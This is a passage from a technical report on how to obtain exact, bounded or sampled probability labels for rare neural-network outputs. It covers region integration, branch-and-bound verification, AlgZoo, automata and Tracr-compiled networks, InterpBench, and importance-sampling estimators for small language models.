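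Step 3 also becomes harder with more inputs. With two inputs, each polytope is a polygon, and integrating a Gaussian over it reduces to a few one-dimensional integrals that standard software evaluates to many digits. With three or more inputs, the Gaussian probability of a polytope generally has no simple formula. Exceptions include a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) and, when the inputs are independent, a box, whose probability is a product with one factor per input.

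### Exact values, certified bounds and approximations

For a network with two inputs, integration can supply a label that is exact apart from rounding error. Rounding needs some care with tail probabilities, because double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10^-16 apart. A program that subtracts the probability of the event not happening from 1 therefore cannot produce a value of 10^-18. It has to add up the probabilities of the polytopes where the event happens.

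A certified bound is a weaker label, consisting of two numbers and a proof that the true probability lies between them. Its usefulness depends on the ratio of the two numbers. If they are 10^-9 and 2 × 10^-9, the label gives the order of magnitude, but if they are 0 and 10^-2, it barely constrains the logarithm. One could still train on such intervals by giving the estimator no penalty inside the interval and a penalty that grows with distance outside it. An interval that starts at zero would then penalise only overestimates.

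A numerical approximation has no proof but may be more accurate than a certified bound. Importance sampling is much easier here than in a language model, because a linear program can search any given polytope for an input that causes the event. If the network has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), doubling all the inputs doubles the output, so we can draw a random direction, calculate how far out along it the event begins, and use the known distribution of a Gaussian vector's length to get the probability of going at least that far. Averaging this probability over directions gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. In the two-unit example, about 600 random directions give a relative error of 10%, while ordinary sampling needs about 490,000 runs for the same error. For training an estimator, a label with an error of a few percent and no certificate seems better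 than a certified interval that covers several orders of magnitude.

### Branch and bound

Most published work on this problem comes from probabilistic verification, which aims to prove statements about how often a network breaks a rule. Proven bounds matter more than precision in that field, and the leading approach is branch and bound. The program divides the input space into boxes and calculates, for each box, a range guaranteed to contain all of the network's outputs on it. If the whole range lies inside the event, the program adds the box's probability to a lower bound on the event's probability. If none of the range does, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

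In the two-unit example, splitting both inputs at 2.5 gives four boxes. The output certainly exceeds 5 if both inputs are above 2.5, which has probability 3.9 × 10^-5, and it certainly does not if both are below. The other two boxes are undecided and have a total probability of 1.2%. The first bounds on the probability of exceeding 5 are therefore 3.9 × 10^-5 and 1.2 × 10^-2, which differ by a factor of about 300. To bring the upper bound within 10% of the lower one, the program could cut x1 between 0 and 5 into about 150 thin strips and split each strip near the line x1 + x2 = 5. Boxes are easy to integrate over, but they fit a slanted boundary badly. This network has only four activation regions, which fit the boundary exactly.

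*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version for general networks and proves that the counting problem is #P-complete. The exact method repeatedly halves the input space and runs an existing verifier twice on each part, once to look for an input that breaks the rule and once to look for one that obeys it. A part is settled when either search proves that no such input exists. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With two inputs, each network took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, the method had not finished after 24 hours. The two-input times are long for networks with at most 280,000 regions, likely because the method has to follow the slanted boundary with boxes down to the resolution of the grid. A program that cut along the neurons' own boundaries would probably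 be much faster.

For larger problems, Marzari and colleagues offer a randomised method called CountingProVe. It splits the space so that roughly half of the violations it has found fall on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining region is small enough for exact counting. It then multiplies the count in that region by 2^s, where s is the number of splits. This estimate is correct on average even if the splits are uneven, because each violation has a 1/2 chance of being kept at every split. To get a lower bound, the method divides each estimate by 2^β and takes the lowest of t repetitions. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this bound is too high is at most 2^(−βt), which is below 1% for β = 0.02 and t = 350. Intervals for the violation rate were about 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points wide and took 34 minutes to 5 hours to compute.

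Those settings make the method unusable for rare events. CountingProVe gets its upper bound on violations by running the same procedure on the inputs that obey the rule and subtracting the result from 1. Shrinking that result by a factor of 2^0.02 lowers it by about 1.4%, so even for an event with probability 10^-9, the average upper bound would be at least 1.4%. A smaller β would help, but t would have to rise in proportion to keep the same confidence, which would mean billions of repetitions for a 10^-9 event.

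### Faster bounds, still far from the tail

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) replaced the slow verifier with quickly computed bounds on the output and processed many boxes in parallel, starting with the most probable. The table shows their results for three networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The inputs are uniformly distributed, and the event is a violation of a safety rule. The exact rates come from an older program that took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network.

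| Network | Exact rate | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

Boetius and colleagues ran this on an old desktop processor without a graphics card, so better hardware could cut the times considerably, but how fast the bounds close matters more. In a space with d inputs, the event's boundary is a surface with d − 1 dimensions. Covering it with boxes of side h takes a number of boxes proportional to h^−(d−1), and their total volume is proportional to h. The undecided volume should therefore shrink in proportion to the number of boxes to the power −1/(d − 1), or −1/4 for five inputs. If the number of boxes grows in proportion to running time, going from 10 seconds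 to an hour should shrink the gap between the bounds by the fourth root of 360, which is about 4.4. The gap shrank by a factor of 4.4 for network 4,3 and 5.4 for network 5,8. It shrank by a factor of 16 for network 4,9, perhaps because a rarer event has a smaller boundary to cover.

On this argument, the difficulty in bounding a rare event is finding the small part of the space where it happens. Once the program has found it, the event isn't necessarily hard to bound. To get there, the program has to rule out everything else, starting with the most probable boxes, but with Gaussian inputs a rare event often lies in the improbable ones.

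The algorithm's running time depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. In another test, Boetius and colleagues checked whether networks that predict a person's income from census data treat men and women alike. With one hidden layer of ten neurons, the program finished within 30 minutes for up to seven input variables but took more than an hour for eight. With four variables, the running time hardly changed for layers of up to 10,000 neurons, although the larger networks were no better at predicting income and may not have computed more complicated functions.

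*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that chooses its boxes more carefully. It runs the network on random points, fits a regression tree to the results, and forms boxes from the tree's splits, which tend to follow the event's boundary. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, this left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after 47 to 386 seconds on a modern graphics card. ProbStar, a program that works through the linear regions directly, left 4.6% to 12% undecided and usually took longer. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the new method left between 8% and 65% undecided after 13 to 34 seconds. The only branch-and-bound method in the comparison was a basic version that always splits a box along its longest side,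 so it is unclear whether the new method beats the one by Boetius and colleagues.

These intervals are of little use as labels for rare events. For one ACAS Xu network, the bounds put the probability of a violation between 0.006% and 4.6%, a ratio of nearly 800. For two others, the lower bound is zero to six decimal places. More computing time would not necessarily help, because the experiments stop splitting boxes with a probability below 10^-5, or below 10^-3 for the rocket controller. Li and colleagues also suggest replacing the unbounded space of Gaussian inputs with a bounded one that holds, for example, 99.999% of the probability. The excluded region has a probability of up to 10^-5, so it could contain an entire rare event. These choices are reasonable for checking whether a controller is safe 95% of the time, but a program for making tail labels would have to drop them and rank boxes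 by how much they contribute to the event.

Branch and bound works with activation regions again if it splits on neurons instead of inputs. In *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025), each split fixes whether one neuron is active. Once a branch has fixed every neuron that could be either active or inactive, the network is linear there and the upper and lower bounds are equal. However, the branches are general polytopes, whose probabilities take a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by sampling, so their results hold with high statistical confidence but not with certainty.

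Their experiments test whether a network keeps its classification with probability at least 95% when Gaussian noise disturbs an image. On handwritten digits (784 inputs), with a limit of two minutes, the better version of the method settled all cases for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 57% for one with ten layers of 1,024. The program by Boetius and colleagues settled 33% and 7%, respectively. The order was reversed on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, where splitting inputs settled 92% of cases and splitting neurons settled 48%. For tail labels, the sampling inside each branch would have to change, because plain samples would almost never land in a polytope with probability 10^-9. Importance sampling, with a linear program to find the polytope, might solve that.

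### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

Small trained networks are closer to the networks that matter than small networks with random weights are, though random weights are convenient. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in four families, each trained on a different algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on the family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

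A network in this family reads n numbers one after another and keeps a hidden state h of d neurons. At each step it computes

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t),

starting from h_0 = 0. After the last number, a third matrix turns the hidden state into n scores, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The three matrices have d² + d + nd entries in total and there are no biases. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the quantity to estimate is the network's accuracy.

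ARC set out to estimate this accuracy from the weights alone, and managed it for the two smallest of three networks.

| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Full explanation, far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full explanation, roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, no competitive estimate |

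The 10-parameter network is a real case where the region method measures a fairly rare event. It has two inputs and should switch its answer on the line x1 = x2. Because there are no biases, the regions are wedges that meet at the origin, and whether the network is right depends only on the direction of the input. In the two wedges that contain the line, the network compares a·x1 with b·x2, where a and b agree to about one part in 2^11, so its boundary is tilted by about 2^-12 radians on each side of the origin. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between its boundary and the correct one. All directions are equally likely, so the error rate is 2^-11/(2π), or about 1 in 13,000. Estimating this rate by sampling, with a relative error of 10%, would take 1.3 million runs.

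ARC worked out what five of the neurons in the 432-parameter network do. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if none was positive), and another computes how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. A third stores the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the latest number. Two more do the same but each leave one earlier number out of the maximum. ARC used maxima that leave out one number to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy, better than the trained one. But the other 11 neurons of the trained network have denser connections, and the errors in the approximations add up. ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

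### Scoring an estimate against sampling

ARC judges how good an estimate is by comparing its mean squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. For the 432-parameter network, one run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about 2.9 million and give a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. A method that works from the weights has to do as well with the same 2.9 million multiplications. Since an estimate for a single network could be right by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. Retraining the network from different random starting points is a better test but takes more computation.

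ARC also has a stricter score, called surprise accounting. It measures, in bits, how unlikely the facts used in an explanation would be by chance, plus whatever remains unexplained. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For the 10-parameter network the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the near-equality of a and b in two wedges. Checking every region of a deep network would fail this test, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the number of surprising facts grows with it.

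ARC has set other researchers the open challenge of matching sampling on the 432-parameter network, and would regard success on most of the larger networks as a major breakthrough. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described the target as "surprisingly difficult to achieve".

### Exact labels for AlgZoo

Brute force over the regions is acceptable for computing labels, even where ARC would not accept it as an explanation. Whoever makes a training set calculates each label only once, and can use a million times more compute on it than the estimator will later use on its prediction.

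The exact error rate of the 32-parameter network is easy to compute. At the first step, each neuron's state depends only on the sign of the first number, which gives two cases. At the second step, four lines through the origin cut each half-plane into at most five wedges, and at the third, four planes cut each resulting piece into at most 14. This gives at most 140 regions, all three-dimensional cones. Comparing the scores and the inputs cuts them into smaller cones. The Gaussian probability of a cone is the share of a sphere's surface that it covers. For a cone with k edges, this share is the sum of the angles at the k corners of the spherical polygon, minus (k − 2)π, all divided by 4π. The error rate is the sum of the probabilities of the cones where the network is wrong.

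The same count for the 432-parameter network gives an upper limit of around 10^33 regions in ten dimensions. The real number is probably much smaller, but complete enumeration still looks infeasible, and branch and bound over ten inputs would leave wide intervals for the probabilities. Measuring the network's accuracy doesn't require either method. The network is wrong 4.7% of the time, so a million runs, which take less than a second, measure its accuracy to about 0.02 percentage points. Exact labels would be useful for rarer events, such as the network preferring a wrong position by a very large margin. Since the network has no biases, averaging over random directions would give good approximations for many of these events, as long as the directions that cause them are not too rare.

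AlgZoo contains too few networks to train an estimator on, though training thousands more on short sequences would take little compute. For now, it is better suited to testing. For example, an estimator trained only on random weights could be tested on predicting the 10-parameter network's error rate of 1 in 13,000, which depends on two coefficients that training has made almost equal.

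## Networks built so that the probability is known in advance

Brute force and integration both start from a finished network and calculate the probability of the rare output. A designer can instead choose a calculation for which that probability is already known and build a network that performs it. Such a network can have many inputs or layers, because the probability used as its label comes from the design.

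### Linear networks with Gaussian inputs

In a linear network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant, with no nonlinear function in between. However many layers there are, together they compute a single linear function a·x + b, where the weights determine a and b. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, the output is normal with mean b and standard deviation |a|, the length of the vector a. Therefore

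P(output > T) = P(Z > (T − b)/|a|),

where Z is standard normal. The designer can also use this formula in reverse. For a label of 10^-18, the threshold T has to be 8.76 standard deviations above the mean, and the weights can stay as they are.

At that threshold, a 1% error in |a| changes the probability by a factor of about 2.2, so an estimator has to combine the layers accurately. But moment propagation already solves this case exactly, and an estimator trained only on linear networks would learn that outputs are always Gaussian, an assumption that failed badly for the network with two ReLU units.

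### Recurrent networks that act as automata

A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the symbol just read determine the next state. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) notes that automata began partly as a discrete model of neural networks.

Suppose the event is that 100 fair bits contain a run of at least 20 ones. An automaton with 21 states can detect it. States 0 to 19 record the length of the current run of ones, and state 20 means that a run of 20 has occurred. A one moves the automaton from state k to state k + 1, and a zero moves it back to state 0, except that it never leaves state 20.

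Let A be the 21 by 21 matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the probability of moving from state k to state j. Each of the first 20 columns contains two entries of 1/2. Let v be the vector with a 1 for state 0 and zeros elsewhere. Then A^100 v lists the probability of each state after 100 bits, and its last entry is the label.

A short recurrence gives the same number. Let a_t be the probability that a run of 20 has occurred within the first t bits. This is zero for t below 20, and a_20 = 2^-20. For the first such run to end at a later bit t, the last 20 bits must be ones, the bit before them must be a zero, and the t − 21 bits before that must contain no run of 20. Hence

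a_t = a_(t−1) + 2^-21 (1 − a_(t−21)).

The bracket is always close to 1, so each of the 80 bits after the twentieth adds about 2^-21. The result is a_100 ≈ 2^-20 + 80 × 2^-21, or about 3.9 × 10^-5. Either calculation takes at most a few thousand operations, while brute force would need 2^100 runs.

A recurrent network can reproduce any finite automaton. *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* (2019) uses a second-order network, in which each input symbol selects the matrix that multiplies the hidden state. If these are the automaton's transition matrices, the network matches the automaton exactly. An ordinary recurrent network instead adds the input's contribution to that of the hidden state, and needs more neurons. The construction in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) uses L(m + 1) neurons for L states and m symbols,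 or 63 for this example, and inserts a blank step after each symbol.

For runs of ones, three ReLU neurons are enough. All three start at zero, and x_t is the bit at step t:

c_t = ReLU(c_(t−1) + 101x_t − 100)

e_t = ReLU(c_(t−1) + 101x_t − 119)

d_t = ReLU(d_(t−1) + e_(t−1))

The neuron c counts the current run of ones, increasing by 1 when the bit is one and resetting when it is zero. The neuron e is positive only when the run has reached 20, and d stays positive once e has been positive. A run of 20 has occurred if d + e is above zero after the last bit. The designer can require a longer run by changing only the constant −119.

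| Run length | Constant in e | Probability | Runs needed to sample it with 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −119 | 3.9 × 10^-5 | 2.6 million |
| 40 | −139 | 2.8 × 10^-11 | 3.5 × 10^12 |
| 60 | −159 | 1.8 × 10^-17 | 5.5 × 10^18 |
| 100 | −199 | 7.9 × 10^-31 | 1.3 × 10^32 |

A Gaussian approximation fails here too. After many bits, c has mean 1 and variance 2, and it is at least 20 with probability 2^-20, or about 10^-6. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives about 2 × 10^-41.

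The computation needed for a label depends on the number of states, so the vocabulary can be large. Brute force is impractical for ten-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000, but the probability is easy to compute with an automaton that distinguishes only a few classes of token. Combining conditions is harder, because the numbers of states multiply. Three conditions with 21 states each need up to 9,261 states, and ten need up to 1.7 × 10^13.

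Some automata are easy to build into a network, but the exact probability that they accept an input is hard to compute. *A Constructive Framework for Nondeterministic Automata via Time-Shared, Depth-Unrolled Feedforward Networks* (2025) shows how to build networks that reproduce automata that can follow several paths at once and accept an input if any path succeeds. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the input's length. But adding up the probabilities of the successful paths would count inputs with several such paths more than once, and avoiding this can require replacing an n-state automaton with one that has up to 2^n states.

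*Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2025) describes feedforward networks that update the probabilities of an automaton's states exactly. So a learned estimator could in principle compute these labels by the same method the designer uses, but it is unclear whether training would produce an estimator that uses it.

### Transformers compiled from programs

Language models are usually transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in its input sequence. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLPs process each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the vectors, which together are called the residual stream.

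*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. For example, one program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks each position with 1 if the letter is "x" and 0 otherwise, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages their marks.

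The compiler first lists the program's operations and every value each could produce. The vocabulary and sequence length are finite, so the list is too. It then translates operations on single positions into MLPs, which act as lookup tables when the values are categories, and operations that combine positions into attention layers. Finally, it arranges these components into layers, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

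The network computes the same thing as the program, so a label for the program also applies to the network. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs of all three kinds in the table, but the input distributions and calculated probabilities are new.

| Program | Random input | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" so far | 30 letters, four equally likely choices | Final share above 0.78 | 4.1 × 10^-10 |
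| Sorting | 10 different numbers from 1 to 50 | First number in the output above 40 | 9.7 × 10^-11 |
| Bracket checking | 40 random brackets of two kinds | The brackets balance | 5.7 × 10^-9 |

The first probability is a binomial sum with seven terms, although there are about 10^18 possible inputs. The second event happens only if the ten numbers are 41 to 50, which is one of about 10^10 possible sets. The third probability is 6,564,120,420 × 2^20 / 4^40, where 6,564,120,420 is the number of ways to nest 20 pairs of brackets, 2^20 is the number of ways to choose their kinds, and 4^40 is the number of possible sequences.

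The threshold of 0.78 lies between two possible shares, 23/30 and 24/30, because with a threshold of exactly 24/30, tiny numerical errors could decide whether the event happened. With the default settings, compiled attention can give a weight of up to about e^-50 to a position it should ignore, and computer arithmetic adds rounding errors.

A compiled network can still be hard to label. If its program checks a large logical formula, counting the inputs it accepts is #P-hard, so the designer has to choose programs whose output distributions can be calculated. RASP also cannot express a computation that ends in a probability for each possible next token, which is what a language model produces. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) still lists program size and the variety of operations as significant limitations of compiling programs into weights.

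One way to get more variety is to generate the programs at random. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checks its proofs with code that draws random Turing machines (simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape) and compiles them into transformers. These machines do not come with formulas for their output probabilities, but one could compute the probabilities by running a small machine on every short input, which would probably be much faster than running the transformer.

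### Choosing how rare the event is

A random network seldom has a suitably rare output unless someone sets the threshold after running it. The designer of a network can choose the probability first, for instance by sampling it log-uniformly between 10^-40 and 1, and then find a threshold or run length that gives approximately that probability. Log-uniform sampling makes every order of magnitude equally common in the training set.

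Different mechanisms can also produce nearly the same probability. A linear network's output is more than six standard deviations above its mean with probability 9.9 × 10^-10. A run of 35 ones in 100 fair bits has probability 9.7 × 10^-10, and 30 particular bits are all ones with probability 9.3 × 10^-10. If the training set contains many groups of networks matched in this way, an estimator can't just learn to associate each type of network with one level of rarity.

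### Known circuits inside large language models

Two preprints from November 2026 compile known computations into existing language models. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, insert a small story generator into Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion parameters. The generator uses only integers, and each of its hidden neurons outputs 1 if a sum z reaches a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs compute this exactly when z and θ are integers:

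ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ).

The large model uses a 16-bit number format that cannot represent every integer above 256 exactly, so Chawla and Dhiman train the generator to keep its sums within limits that avoid rounding. In their tests, the compiled version produced the same characters as a separate integer version. The generator is a trained network, so its tail probabilities are unknown, but the same technique should work for an automaton.

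In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiles arithmetic and logical circuits into models with three and four billion parameters. This could let us label a very large network with the exact probability of an output. For example, if a prompt asks for the sum of two random integers between 0 and 999,999, the answer is 1,999,998 with probability 10^-12.

That label is correct only if the circuit makes essentially no mistakes. In 16-bit arithmetic, one of Sah's models solved 99.17% of 1,200 six-digit problems and the other solved all of them. Even a perfect score on 1,200 problems only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 400, so the proofs matter more than the test scores for tail labels. Sah proves that the carries in multiplication are exact in 32-bit arithmetic, but their accuracy in 16-bit arithmetic has only been measured.

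These models narrow the gap in size less than their parameter counts suggest, because the circuits use less than 0.06% of the weights by Sah's count. An estimator could do well by finding the circuit and ignoring the other weights, but this may not work when a rare output depends on many parts of a model.

### Trained networks with a known circuit

Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights. They also give each variable its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often store many variables in overlapping directions. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get more realistic weights by training new transformers to work in the same way as compiled ones. The collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

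Gupta and colleagues' method swaps activations between inputs. In the program that computes the share of "x", one MLP marks which letters are "x". Suppose the new network reads "aca", but the activations of its corresponding MLP are replaced with those from "xxx". The same swap in the compiled network would change the final share from 0 to 1, so training penalises the new network unless its output also changes to 1. A second penalty applies if swapping a component outside the intended circuit changes the output. They found that without this penalty, other components also affected the result.

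They compared the weights and behaviour of these networks with those of conventionally trained networks. The first measure in the table is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two weight distributions, which is zero if they are identical. For the second, they removed the components that a circuit-finding program marked as unimportant and measured how closely the resulting changes in accuracy matched those of conventionally trained networks.

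| Network | Difference in weights from an ordinary network | Correlation with ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with both penalties | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with the first penalty only | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The first column covers only one program, and the second averages five. The weight distributions also ignore how the weights are arranged. Shuffling all the weights in a network would ruin it without changing their distribution. So the 0.16 shows that the individual weights have realistic sizes, but an estimator might still find regularities in how they are arranged.

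These networks are more realistic, but their labels are no longer exact. Gupta and colleagues checked that the main 16 networks matched their programs on 4,000 to 24,000 random inputs each. Even with no errors on 24,000 inputs, the true error rate could be about 1 in 8,000. If the program produces an output once in a billion inputs, the trained network might produce it a hundred thousand times more often. One of the models added later, which replaces each number with how many others are smaller, has a measured error rate of about 1 in 2,800. When sequences are short and vocabularies are small, running the trained network on every possible input can give an exact label for the network itself. For example, sequences of ten letters with four choices each give about a million inputs.

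Training is also slow. Gupta and colleagues report one to eight hours per network, so training 100,000 networks on a single graphics card would take 11 to 91 years. *MIB* (2025) reports 70 hours for one larger model of the same type, on a much faster card.

Later work has mostly reused these models or the method behind them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds a benchmark from 84 of them, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same method to make compiled transformers more realistic. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains existing language models to reproduce a compiled network's internal representations. This work is useful for testing interpretability methods, but a set of fewer than a hundred programs is too small to train an estimator.

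### Learning the builder's habits

An estimator trained on designed networks may learn how the designer builds them instead of how networks produce rare outputs. In the three-neuron counter, the constant in e alone determines the label. An estimator could learn that lowering this constant by one roughly halves the probability, and it would score almost perfectly on every counter of this type. But it would fail on the 63-neuron version, which detects the same runs with the same probability but has no such constant.

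Compilers also leave regular patterns in the weights they produce. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes ALTA, a compiler that gives each rule in a program its own dimension in an MLP. An estimator could count these dimensions to guess how complicated the program is. Compiled weights are regular enough that researchers have trained models to decode them, as in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024).

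Some of these habits are easy to hide without changing the label. The designer can reorder the neurons, or multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In a compiled transformer, the designer can rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it. Lindner and colleagues suggest this as a way to stop the variables from lining up with single dimensions. The weights are then no longer mostly zero, but the network still follows the same algorithm.

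Compressing the network changes more of it but can make the label wrong. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that reduced the residual stream of the "x" program from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. A compressed sorting network also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but it appeared to represent each number's target position differently from the original. As with the InterpBench models, nearly perfect accuracy is not enough for a tail label unless someone counts the errors.

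A more direct test would be to train an estimator on one builder's networks and test it on another builder's networks that compute the same functions. Transformers trained to be sparse would be a harder test. In the sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, but the models learned their mechanisms during training.

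Trained networks sometimes contain program-like mechanisms. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) tried to recover programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. It often found short programs in models that also worked on sequences longer than those in training. It did not succeed with models that failed on longer sequences, which suggests that their mechanisms were more entangled. Compiled programs could therefore be reasonable examples for training an estimator to work on models that handle longer sequences, but they may teach it little about models that don't.

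## Small language models labelled by four billion samples

Trained transformers have realistic weights, but no formula gives their output probabilities, and even small ones accept too many possible inputs to check them all, so the remaining option is to sample on a very large scale. Wu and Hilton did this for three small language models, and their data seem to be the closest existing thing to a training set for rare outputs of trained transformers. They used the labels to compare four hand-designed estimators. They also fitted a correction to each estimator's results, which is in effect a very small learned estimator.

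### The label set

The three models have one, two and four layers. Each assigns a score, or logit, to every token in a vocabulary of 48,262 and outputs the token with the highest logit. The event is that the model outputs a particular target token.

The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long and come from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words and Spanish words. All eight draw the token at each position independently. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and counted how often it output each token. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. With hexadecimal inputs, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so they used them all. This gave 5,926 labels from about 10^11 runs. The labels take fairly little compute because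 one batch of runs measures the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

### How accurate the labels are

With n = 2^32 runs, the relative error of a label is about 1/sqrt(np).

| True probability | Expected hits | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| 10^-6 | 4,295 | 1.5% |
| 10^-7 | 429 | 5% |
| 10^-8 | 43 | 15% |
| 10^-9 | 4.3 | 48% |

Choosing tokens by their measured probability biases the labels upward at the bottom of the range. A measured probability above 10^-9 requires at least five hits. A token with a true probability of 4.7 × 10^-10 gets two hits on average, but about one such token in twenty gets five or more by chance, which makes its label at least 2.5 times too high.

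Exact labels would remove both problems, but computing them is infeasible here. The noise has little effect on comparisons between estimators. For probabilities near 10^-9, a perfect estimator would have an average Itakura-Saito loss of roughly 0.1 because of the noise, while the four estimators had average losses between 1.4 and 2.5. The labels are probably also accurate enough to train an estimator, since a 50% error changes a label's natural logarithm by about half a unit and the logarithms span nine units.

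The small number of networks is a bigger obstacle to training. Each token has its own output weights, which adds some variety, but all the labels for a model depend on the same layers. An estimator that reads weights would have only three examples of how such layers process an input. Labelling 10,000 small transformers in the same way, on one distribution each, would take about 4 × 10^13 runs.

### Two estimators that search for the event

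Wu and Hilton gave each of four estimators a budget of about 2^16 = 65,536 runs per target token. Two of the estimators use importance sampling, which replaces the original input distribution p with another distribution q and weights each input x by p(x)/q(x). The two differ in how they choose q.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds q one position at a time.

1. Draw 256 inputs, at first from the original distribution.
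2. For each input, compute the gradient of the target token's logit. This approximates how much the logit would rise if a different token stood at a given position.
3. Average the gradients to get a score s_i(v) for each token v at each position i.
4. Make high-scoring tokens more likely by setting q_i(v) proportional to p_i(v) exp(s_i(v)/T), where T is a temperature. A lower temperature favours high scores more strongly.
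5. Repeat for 256 rounds, giving recent gradients more weight, and average the importance-sampling estimates from all rounds.

ITGIS still samples each token independently. If a model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, ITGIS cannot make matching pairs more common without favouring particular tokens.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can favour combinations of tokens because it makes q(x) proportional to p(x) exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit on the whole input. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x) in the long run. The program runs 32 walks in parallel, discards the first 1,024 steps of each and records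 the next 2,048. It weights every recorded input by exp(−M(x)/T) to correct for the walk's bias towards high logits. The estimate is the fraction of the total weight on inputs that produce the target.

Both methods need a temperature. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton tried nine values and kept the one that worked best on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3. They then applied these settings to rarer tokens, and a learned estimator would also have to generalize from more common events to rarer ones. Wu and Hilton think tuning on more and rarer tokens would have helped moderately.

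### Two estimators that extrapolate from ordinary inputs

The other two estimators run the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its internal activations, without searching for an input that causes the event.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's last activations, the 512 numbers from which it computes the logits.

1. Rescale the activations so that each direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
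2. Find the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output the target.
3. Split each activation into a part along this vector and a remainder.
4. Treat the two parts as independent and combine every first part with every remainder. This gives 65,536^2 = 2^32 artificial activations.
5. Return the share of these that would produce the target.

The program counts the combinations that produce the target without listing all four billion. A combination produces the target if the target's logit exceeds every other logit. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality, so for a given remainder, the first parts that satisfy all of them form a single interval. The program sorts the first parts once and looks up how many fall inside each interval.

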